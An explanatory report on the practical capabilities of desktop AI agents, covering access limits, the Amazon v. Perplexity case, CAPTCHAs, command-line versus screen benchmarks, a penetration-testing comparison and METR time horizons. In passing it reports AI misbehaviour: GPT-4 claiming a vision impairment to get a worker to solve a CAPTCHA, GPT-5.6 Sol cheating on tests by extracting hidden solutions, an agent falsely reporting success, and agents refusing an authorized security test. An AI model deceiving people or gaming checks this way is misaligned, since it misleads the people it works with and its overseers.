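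The agent can turn the example laptop off, but it can't turn it on again unless it scheduled a restart beforehand, and a scheduled restart won't work if the battery is empty. While the laptop is off, the model is still available on its remote server, but the scaffold that carries out its requests isn't running. If the disk is encrypted, someone usually has to enter a password after a restart before the developer's files become readable, and an agent installed among those files can't start until then.

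Physical access also gives the developer powers that her account lacks. The kernel checks permissions only while it is running, so she could start the laptop from a USB stick with another operating system and, if the disk is unencrypted, read every file on it, including other users' files. These powers are a large part of set H that lies outside set A, although few everyday tasks need them.

An agent can sometimes get a physical act done by asking a person to do it. If it can send email, it can ask a colleague to plug in the backup drive. One can extend Miller's idea of authority to people who act on a program's requests. A person's response is much harder to predict than a program's, so the limits of this authority are even harder to determine.

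### Identity checks and signatures

A bank must verify a person's identity before opening an account for them. It typically asks for a name, date of birth, address and official identification number, and an online application may also require a photo of a passport and a short video of the applicant's face. Cloud providers often ask only for a phone number and a payment card. The agent could fill in much of either form from the tax records in the home folder, but it would be applying as the developer because it has no legal identity. She would have to appear in the video herself, though realistic generated video has made this check less reliable.

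Under the E-SIGN Act, a US federal law from 2000, an electronic symbol or process can count as a signature if a person adopts it with the intent to sign. Under the same law, a contract doesn't fail merely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. An agent can therefore press the button that concludes a contract, but the contract binds the developer or her company. Whether she is bound by a purchase she neither requested nor saw is less clear and probably depends on what she had authorized the agent to do. A document that needs a notary still requires her to appear, in person or by video.

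### Consent by the service: Amazon v. Perplexity

The website may object to the agent even if the developer has logged in and told the agent what to do. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading US case on whether a customer's permission is enough. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025. It accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and for refusing to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

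Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, which penalizes unauthorized access to a computer. On March 9, 2026, the district court granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet's assistant off Amazon during the lawsuit. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes Judge Maxine Chesney's finding that Comet enters accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the customer's permission did not change her conclusion. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, paused the injunction before it took effect.

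On August 4, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction without ruling that a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the central passages. The judges concluded that the users had "accessed" Amazon's computers through their own computers. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person", and found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon by supplying it. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent. Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law, which is broader than the CFAA, failed at this stage for the same reason.

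The court limited its ruling to "access" under the CFAA on the evidence before it, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, points out that if users are the ones who access the site, Amazon might bring claims against them instead. He also expects courts to examine how much a provider helps its users, since a provider that does enough could be the one accessing the site. The developer runs her agent on her own laptop, which seems close to the facts the Ninth Circuit considered. A court might rule differently on an agent that a company runs on its own servers.

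FindLaw reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on August 18 to rehear the case. The court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint later that month. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) describes a November hearing at which the judge indicated that at least one claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the latest ruling, from around December 1, removed part of the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The courts have therefore not settled whether a customer's permission is enough. For now, the CFAA theory has failed on appeal, and a shop can still forbid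 agents in its contract with the customer.

A shop can also block an agent without waiting for a court. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" broke the conditions they had accepted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them, much as an agent can have a helper program sign with an SSH key that the agent can't read.

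Both sides have commercial reasons for their positions. Amazon objects that agents bypass its personalized shopping pages. Perplexity argued that Amazon wants people to see its advertising, and that agents "don't have eyeballs", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. An agent may lack the consent Amazon gives a customer who shops by hand, even if it uses the same browser and password.

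### CAPTCHAs and human helpers

Many sites try to keep programs out with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Image puzzles no longer separate the two well. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer reported that their software solved 100% of the challenges they tested from Google's widely used reCAPTCHAv2. They found no significant difference in how many challenges humans and bots had to solve to get through. They also found evidence that the system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history, which would favor an agent working in the developer's own browser.

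That study is two years old and covers one system. Models have since become better at interpreting images, but sites can also change their tests, so current agents may not pass every current CAPTCHA. Some agents stop at a CAPTCHA and ask the user to take over. In those cases the barrier is the agent's willingness, the fourth condition for effective capability, and the agent may still be able to solve the test.

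An agent that can't solve a CAPTCHA may ask a person to do it. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes a test in which the model asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve one. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. Researchers assisted the model during the test, so it is poor evidence that GPT-4 could have done this alone, but it does show that a person may help an agent without knowing it is one.

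Strangers can solve puzzles and plug in cables, but they can't supply the developer's fingerprint or pass a bank's identity check as her. The agent needs the developer herself for those steps, and she may be easy to persuade. She started the task and wants it finished, so she probably expects a login request on her phone.

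## Command line and screen: which tasks each can reach

Suppose the developer approves the login on her phone and goes to lunch. The agent now has her session and files. How much it finishes before she returns depends partly on its interface, the second of the four conditions for effective capability. The two main kinds of interface are the command-line interface (CLI) and the graphical user interface (GUI), which an agent operates from screenshots.

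In tests from 2025 and 2026, agents limited to commands failed at many tasks that agents using the screen completed, even though code can produce nearly every effect that a mouse can.

### Three substitutes for a click

When the developer changes a heading's font and clicks "Save", the lasting effect is a few altered bytes in a file, and a program can make the same change without a mouse. Word and PowerPoint files, for example, are zip archives made up mostly of text files, so a short Python script can open one, change the font and save it without running Word or PowerPoint.

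Code can also get the application to do the work. Many applications have an interface for other programs, usually called an API. LibreOffice, a free office suite, has one called UNO. *HybridCUA* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that used UNO to edit a six-slide presentation. The agent found the two slides with a placeholder for a speaker's photo, turned their backgrounds pale yellow, saved the file and checked that the other four slides hadn't changed.

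If neither of these works, code can generate the click itself. The Python line `pyautogui.click(906, 287)` clicks at that point on the screen, and most applications respond as they would to a physical mouse click. Chen and colleagues built an agent that clicks this way, by sending small Python programs to its main tool, which runs shell commands. macOS and the Windows secure desktop restrict such clicks, but the same restrictions apply to an agent that clicks through a dedicated screen tool.

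But the model needs a way to identify what is at (906, 287). An agent whose scaffold returns only text can take a screenshot but can't view it. It may be able to use the accessibility interface, which describes buttons and menus as text for blind users' screen readers, but in many applications those descriptions are poor.

When the model does see the screen, code can operate it faster than the model could click by click. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (MAI-UI Team, 2026) describes how Qwen-UI-Agent, an Alibaba agent that uses both interfaces, played a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti. It had to score at least 100 without using the browser's developer tools. Because the obstacles keep moving while the model processes a screenshot, the agent wrote a program that monitored the screen for obstacles and pressed the jump key. The program failed when the game switched to night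 mode and the obstacles were no longer dark. The agent saw the change in the screenshots and rewrote the detection code, and the new version scored 156.

### Hidden state, undocumented defaults and missing commands

The first two substitutes avoid the screen, but they depend on knowing how an application stores its data. An application usually loads a file into memory and works on that copy. If an agent then edits the file on disk, the application may not detect the change, and the next "Save" replaces the agent's edit with the old contents. In a test by the MAI-UI Team, an early version of Qwen-UI-Agent added a chart to a spreadsheet by script, ran a second script that counted the charts, and reported success even though the chart was empty. A later version reopened the file to check the result, found that a leftover copy of the application would overwrite the chart, and closed that copy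 before finishing.

Defaults cause subtler errors. When a person adds a sphere in FreeCAD, a program for technical drawing, FreeCAD gives it the internal name "Sphere", and the person can then type a different label. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, gave a command-line agent the task of adding a sphere labeled "Planet". The agent created a suitable sphere but also used "Planet" as the internal name, so the automatic check found no object called "Sphere" and failed the task. In another task, the agent had to change the default sample format in Audacity, an audio editor. It guessed a plausible name for the setting and changed that, but Audacity stores the format as a numeric code under `Quality/DefaultSampleFormat`. A person can pick the format from a menu without knowing the setting's name or code.

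An agent could still do these tasks with code. Audacity's source code is public, so with enough effort the agent could look up the setting. This is harder than using the menu, where a person can see the options, because an agent that works on the files has to find out that they exist.

Some applications have no usable commands or API and store their data in a format only they can read. Chen and colleagues list such applications among the limits of their approach. To use them, an agent has to generate clicks or reverse-engineer the format, which is rarely worth the effort for a single task.

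### OpenComputer: free coding on selected tasks

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) compared the two interfaces with few restrictions on the command-line agent. Its benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, including browsers, office programs and creative software. After each attempt, a checking program inspects the application's state and the saved files.

The comparison covered only the 14 applications and 343 tasks that the researchers judged suitable for a terminal. The command-line agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code. It could write any Bash or Python code and use CLI-Anything, a collection of ready-made commands for desktop applications. It passed 67.2% of the tasks, in 141 seconds on average. The same model working through the screen passed 73.0%, in 622 seconds. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, also working through the screen, passed 75.2%, in 288 seconds.

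For Sonnet the difference is about 20 tasks out of 343, so it might widen or disappear if the test were repeated. The difference in speed is much larger. Dividing the average time by the success rate gives about 210 seconds of work per completed task by command line and about 850 by screen. If the developer can easily tell when a task has failed, she might prefer to start with the command-line agent and retry the failures by screen.

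The task selection favored the command line. If every excluded task counts as a failure, the command-line agent completed only about 23% of the full benchmark, while Sonnet completed 64.4% using the screen. The 23% is a lower bound, since an agent free to write its own code would surely have solved some of the excluded tasks. The benchmark's checking programs are evidence of this, because they run from the command line and read the state of all 33 applications through channels such as UNO, profile databases and the browser's debugging interface. Code that can read a setting through one of these channels can often change it too, though not always safely while the application is running.

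The benchmark also leaves out 17 tasks that the researchers generated but could not check without looking at the result. For example, a checking program can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but may be unable to tell whether the arrow visibly joins them. Leaving these tasks out also favors the command line. But Zhou and colleagues, who reused many of the tasks, describe the original instructions as step-by-step and oriented toward the screen, which would help an agent that clicks. There is no way to calculate how far these biases cancel. Still, the comparison shows that free coding comes close to screen control on work that suits coding, and takes much less time.

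### GUI vs. CLI: a comparison without free coding

The June 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues appears at first to contradict this. They took tasks from OpenComputer, rewrote the instructions to describe only the desired outcome, and added some tasks for balance, for a total of 440 tasks in 18 applications. Screen and command-line agents received the same goals, starting states and checks. The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, OpenAI's Codex with the newer GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. Codex with GPT-5.4 passed 24.3%.

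These command-line agents were not free to run arbitrary code. They were instructed to make every change through CLI-Anything's commands or application commands that CLI-Anything recommends. They could use the shell to find and run those commands and to inspect files, but not to change a file with Python, a text-processing tool or a shell redirection. If no suitable command existed, they had to declare the task infeasible. The researchers set this rule to compare the interfaces without measuring general coding skill, and they warn against reading the results as a limit on unrestricted agents.

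An agent had to relabel four objects in a FreeCAD file. The CLI-Anything command for FreeCAD couldn't read FreeCAD's own file format and crashed, so the agent gave up, as instructed. An agent free to write code could have used FreeCAD's Python interface, which can change labels in a few lines.

The researchers then measured how much the missing commands had lowered performance. The original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the benchmark's individual checks. Codex with GPT-5.5 received the checking programs' code and wrote or repaired commands until every check could be satisfied, with a person approving each phase. With the new and repaired commands, the same model passed 69.3% of the tasks, ten percentage points more than the best screen agent.

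| Type of work | Screen, GPT-5.4 | Command line, GPT-5.5 | Command line after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game development | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CAD and 3D | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
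| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| All 440 tasks | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

The 69.3% is not a fair score for a command-line agent, because the model that repaired the commands had seen what the checks would look for. It is more useful for separating two of the conditions for effective capability. After the repair, the interface made it possible to pass every check, yet the agent still failed about three tasks in ten. Those failures mostly concern the third condition, whether the model finds the right sequence of actions. The repair also shows that GPT-5.5 could write the missing tools once it knew exactly what the result should look like. It is still unknown whether a model can do this without the checks, which an agent on the developer's laptop would not have.

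The individual rows need some caution. The web percentages are consistent with a set of only 17 tasks, and the declines in documents and spreadsheets after the repair amount to two or three tasks each, which may be due to chance. The failure to improve on web tasks is not very surprising, because much of a website's state is on someone else's server and the browser is often the only way the user can change it.

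Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 working as a screen agent. They attributed 61.3% to errors in carrying out a sequence of steps, such as skipping a confirmation or stopping too early, and the rest to not finding the right menu or control. On 176 tasks, step-by-step instructions with menu paths cut the average time by a fifth but raised the success rate only from 59.7% to 60.2%, so knowing where to click was evidently not the main difficulty.

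### Three hundred images and one slide

Two jobs on the example laptop show why the results vary so much by type of work. The developer has 300 screenshots in the project's `docs` folder and wants none of them wider than 1,200 pixels. Song, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CoAct-1*, use a similar job to explain why agents need code. With the image tool ImageMagick installed, one command is enough:

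`find docs -name '*.png' -exec mogrify -resize '1200x>' {} +`

The command finds every PNG image in the folder and its subfolders and shrinks those that are too wide. A second command can list the new widths, so the agent can check all 300 results without looking at the images. The main danger is that `mogrify` overwrites the originals, so a wrong number would spoil the whole folder in seconds.

By screen, the agent might open each image, choose a menu item, enter the width, confirm, save and close. That is six actions per image, or 1,800 in all. GPT-5.4 took 16.5 seconds per step in OpenComputer, so at one action per step the job would take more than eight hours. Errors also accumulate. If each action succeeds independently with probability 0.999, the chance that all 1,800 succeed is 0.999^1800, or about 17%. An agent would do better if it combined actions, noticed its mistakes or found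 an image program with a batch function, and the developer would not do this job by hand either.

The other job is a slide in her presentation. She wants the diagram centered and the caption underneath to look right. Centering is easy to express in code, because a PowerPoint file records the position and width of every object. On a slide of width W, a diagram of width w is centered when its left edge is at

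x = (W − w) / 2

A standard widescreen slide is 12,192,000 units wide, at 914,400 units to the inch. To center a diagram half as wide as the slide, a script can set the diagram's left edge to 3,048,000 in the file, which positions it more precisely than a person can by dragging it.

The slide may still look wrong. If the picture has an inch of blank space along its left side, the visible part sits half an inch too far to the right, even though the box is centered. The caption is harder to predict because the file contains its text, font and box, but the presentation program decides where the lines break when it draws the slide. If the caption runs to a third line and covers the edge of the table below, the file may contain no record of the overlap. Wei and colleagues make the general point that file formats and APIs expose spatial layout and alignment only in part.

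The agent therefore has to look at the slide, but it doesn't necessarily have to click anything. It can convert the presentation to an image with a command, look at the image, change a number in the file and repeat. If it converts with LibreOffice, the lines may break differently than in PowerPoint, so the final check should be in the program the developer will use. Because a screen agent can both see the screen and use a mouse, it's easy to credit the mouse for what the agent can do just by seeing. To judge a slide by eye, an agent needs only a model that accepts images and a scaffold that passes them on. It needs a mouse only when the application offers no other way to make the change.

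### How agents divide the work

An agent with both interfaces can use code for one part of a task and the screen for another. CoAct-1, an early system of this kind from August 2025, combined an agent that planned the work, one that wrote and ran programs, and one that clicked. Song and colleagues tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software. It completed 35.73% of the tasks when only the programming agent was available to carry them out, 50.68% with only the clicking agent, and 60.76% with both. The programming agent did worst on a group of tasks in a browser, an email program and a video player, completing 16.17% of them compared with 58.80% for the clicking agent. CoAct-1 used models that are now well over a year old, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but later agents have also done better with both interfaces.

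Giving a screen agent a shell can evidently make it worse if it hasn't been trained when to use one. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that when they gave a shell to four existing screen agents, the agents' OSWorld scores fell by 2.5 to 11.5 points. One of the four used the shell for only 0.15% of its steps. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 38.8% to 18.4%.

Chen and colleagues then trained that smaller model on examples of both command-line and screen work and rewarded it for choosing a suitable interface. The trained model, HybridCUA-9B, completed 53.6% of OSWorld tasks and used the command line for 64.0% of its steps. A version trained the same way with only the screen reached 50.4%, so most of the improvement came from the training itself. Adding the command line raised the score by about three points and cut the average number of steps from 22.1 to 14.0.

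The trained agent's choices between the command line and the screen follow the difference between the images and the slide. It used the command line for 85.8% of its steps when editing content and 98.4% when checking results, but used the screen for 58.4% when adjusting the position of things. It used the command line for 84% of steps in operating-system tasks and the screen for 74% of steps in Chrome.

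Qwen-UI-Agent, which is larger, divides its work more evenly between the command line and the screen. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, it succeeded at 79.5% of tasks. Commands made up 40.7% of its actions there and appeared in 92.0% of the tasks. On the longer tasks of OSWorld-v2, commands made up 55.1% of its actions. In one task, it had to find a photo of a particular city in a folder. It wrote a script that pasted all the photos into a single labeled picture, then looked at that instead of opening them one by one.

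After further training, the agent also checked its work on the screen more often. The share of attempts in which it made a change by command and then inspected the result on the screen rose from 40.2% to 52.4%, a pattern the MAI-UI Team summarizes as "Bash as hands, GUI as eyes". In one bookkeeping task, the earlier version relied on text extracted from receipts and entered a "Cash Out" as income. The later version opened the image of the receipt, recognized the payment as an expense, and read the spreadsheet back before it stopped.

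## Agents and people given the same machine: skill, speed and reliability

A person and an agent using the same machine under the same account have the same permissions, so any difference in what they get done comes from interface, skill or willingness. Few researchers have compared the two this way outside a benchmark. The closest comparison is a Stanford-led study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025).

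### Ten professionals and eight agents on one network

In penetration testing, an organization invites specialists to look for ways into its own systems and report them. In one study, ten professionals and eight agents tested a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's consent. They all worked from the same kind of virtual machine, which ran a version of Linux for security work. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of each agent's run.

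Two of the eight agents used ARTEMIS, a scaffold that Lin and colleagues built for the study. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns work to sub-agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before the agent submits it. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, while the other used several models as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Findings earned points for technical difficulty and severity. The table shows the three highest scorers, the lowest-scoring professional and the other agents that found anything.

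| Rank of 15 | Participant | Valid findings | Share of submissions valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 57% | 23.6 |
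| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 |

The same people designed ARTEMIS and the scoring, but its second place depends little on the formula. The better ARTEMIS version ranks third by number of valid findings or by difficulty alone, and second by severity alone. It was weaker than most of the professionals on false alarms. Two of its eleven submissions were invalid, as were five of the eleven from the GPT-5 version, while eight of the ten professionals submitted nothing invalid.

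GPT-5 appears in the table three times, with scores from 19.4 to 53.2. The model and the machine were the same each time, so the scaffold must account for much of the difference, though chance may account for some because each setup was run only once. Codex said it was finished in under 20 minutes, whereas ARTEMIS kept notes and a task list, summarized its progress when the model's context filled up, and continued for 16 hours.

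Ten people and one run per agent are too few for statistical tests, as the researchers acknowledge. Real attackers would also have met more resistance, because the IT department knew about the test and approved suspicious actions it would normally have blocked. All the models date from 2025, though, and newer ones would probably do better.

### A console and an old server

The interface affected which flaws the testers found. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote console, which displays another computer's screen in a browser window. ARTEMIS couldn't operate a browser by mouse and keyboard. It searched for known problems with the console software, submitted some minor ones and moved on without finding the serious flaw.

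The other flaw was on a server with encryption so outdated that modern browsers would not load its page. Six professionals found the same flaw on a newer server of that type, but none found it on the old one, because they gave up when the browser failed. Both versions of ARTEMIS found it, since a command-line program can connect to a page that a browser won't load. The professionals also had command lines, so they could have done the same.

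Screen control has improved since then, and a current agent with both interfaces might find both flaws. To test whether ARTEMIS had lacked the technical skill or had only failed to think of the right approach, Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each of them at least once, so they concluded that it had more trouble recognizing a promising pattern than carrying out the technical work. The agent was therefore failing the third of the four conditions for effective capability. The evidence is thin, because the agent had only one attempt at each hint level. According to the results table, it found the console flaw when it knew only which machine to examine, but missed it with the most detailed hint.

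### Refusals

Three agents found nothing. Incalmo, a security scaffold with a rigid plan of work, accepted the task but got stuck early. Claude Code and MAPTA, another security scaffold, refused the task, so only Incalmo's score of zero reflects a lack of ability.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused when run in Claude Code, and GPT-5 refused in MAPTA, but neither refused in ARTEMIS, which used both models. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffolds and their instructions. An agent must therefore be willing to do a task as well as able to do it, but one agent's refusal is weak evidence about what the same model will do in another scaffold.

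The refusals may have been reasonable. The professionals had met the researchers by video and agreed to the university's rules, so they had good reason to believe the test was authorized. An agent usually has only a sentence in its prompt saying so, which anyone could have written.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks newer models with a measure it calls the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times per task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

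p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, and b describes how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × 4^(−1/b).

A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR first reported 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a b of about 0.58, and the same curve would reach 99% at a task length of about seven seconds. That last estimate isn't reliable, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. Even the gap between 50% and 80% depends partly on the choice of curve. METR (2026) estimated in March that reasonable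 alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

During 2026, models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure their time horizons reliably. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR estimated its horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was counted, and considers neither figure reliable.

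In November METR published a new version with much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about one human work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, though the doubling time is consistent with the earlier trend of about four months.

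The update also included tasks that require judgment, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

An agent with a one-week horizon can't necessarily replace the developer for a week. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who don't know the project. Because the developer knows her project, she may need an hour for a change that would take a newcomer a day, and much of what she knows isn't in any file the agent can read.

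### Real work

Agents do less well on tasks from people's actual jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update on the company's own research, estimates that its coding agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. The type of work matters at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

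In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures to argue that METR's measure greatly overstates what agents can do in practice. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, compared with four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because an expert who knows a codebase may work up to ten times faster than the people METR times. But multiplying OpenAI's 16 minutes by ten still gives less than three hours, even though its researchers had newer models than Mythos Preview. Naam seems right that a gap remains, though its size is uncertain.

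In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research organization Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* tests agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on these projects, an average of about 25 hours per project. Human judges compare an agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.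 Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the best current agent would probably score above 15.8%.

The agents scored low despite having plenty of tools. Each could use both a command line and the screen of a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications. It had up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor if it needed one. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture instead of rendering one from the 3D model.

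Agents' success rate on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as the human working time rises, so the center considers METR's method unsuitable for it. Agents still cannot do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, yet they finish some jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the index's projects are well defined and relatively self-contained, so an agent that completed them all might still be unable to do a whole job.

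The projects also set a higher standard than matching whatever the person at the same computer can do. The developer probably can't design an engagement ring or animate an advertisement. Even a poor attempt by the agent might well be better than hers, so its 15.8% may exceed what she would score. On her own project she is the specialist, so her work might well be better than the agent's.

### Compounding errors

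The chance of making a mistake grows with the number of steps in a task, and resizing the developer's images by screen would take 1,800 actions. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing even 100 independent steps without a mistake. To do so nine times in ten, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

If an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step and errors are independent, its chance of success falls to 80% after 22 steps and to 50% after 69. The second step count is about three times the first, whatever the success rate per step. For Opus 4.5, METR's 50% horizon was about eleven times its 80% horizon. The choice of curve may explain some of that difference, but a steady accumulation of independent errors is probably not the whole explanation. METR's results for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17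 minutes, suggest that success often depended more on whether the model could do a particular task than on luck along the way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by Yuan and colleagues, is a benchmark of long tasks whose steps depend on one another. An agent has to carry information between desktop applications to produce a finished document or other result. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes a scaffold tested on OSWorld 2.0, reports that the benchmark has 108 professional tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. Some tasks need information or authorization from the user, which a simulated user provides. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that agents fail by losing track of a constraint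 or an intermediate result, missing changes they can't see on the screen, and not checking their work.

Each task gets both a partial score and an all-or-nothing score, which can differ widely. If a task has ten equally weighted checks and an agent passes each independently with probability 0.95, its average partial score is 95%, but it passes all ten only about 60% of the time. The all-or-nothing score matters to a client who needs a correct tax return, but the partial score may matter more to someone who will review and correct a draft.

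### Checking and retrying

The 37% assumes that the agent never notices a mistake. Now suppose it checks every step, the check catches a share c of the errors, and the agent repeats a step until the check passes. If correct work always passes, the chance that a step ends correctly is

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × (1 − c))

A check that catches half the errors raises the chance of finishing all 100 steps from 37% to about 60%. One that catches nine in ten raises it to about 90%, even though the model is no better at each step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, attributes much of the growth in horizons to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

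In programming, an agent can often check its work easily by running a test or reading a file back, but in other work, checking can be almost as hard as the task. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human judges accepted. A judge has to open the 3D model and look at it to discover that the bathroom picture was fake, which requires the skill with applications that the agents lack. The center still found it useful to have a second agent criticize the work, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output.

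The agent can also repeat the whole task. If each attempt succeeds independently 37% of the time, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.63^5, or about 90%. This helps only if someone can identify the successful attempt. GPT-5's attempts were also far from independent. It always failed on a third of the tasks about as long as its time horizon, so retries could not have raised its success rate on tasks of that length above roughly two-thirds.

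An agent that repeats its work until a check passes may also find a way to pass the check without doing the work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work at OpenAI that appears finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct. A developer might find it quicker to redo a small task than to look for such a mistake.

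### Speed, parallel copies and fatigue

METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. This is partly because agents write code quickly, and partly because they need fewer attempts and look up less.

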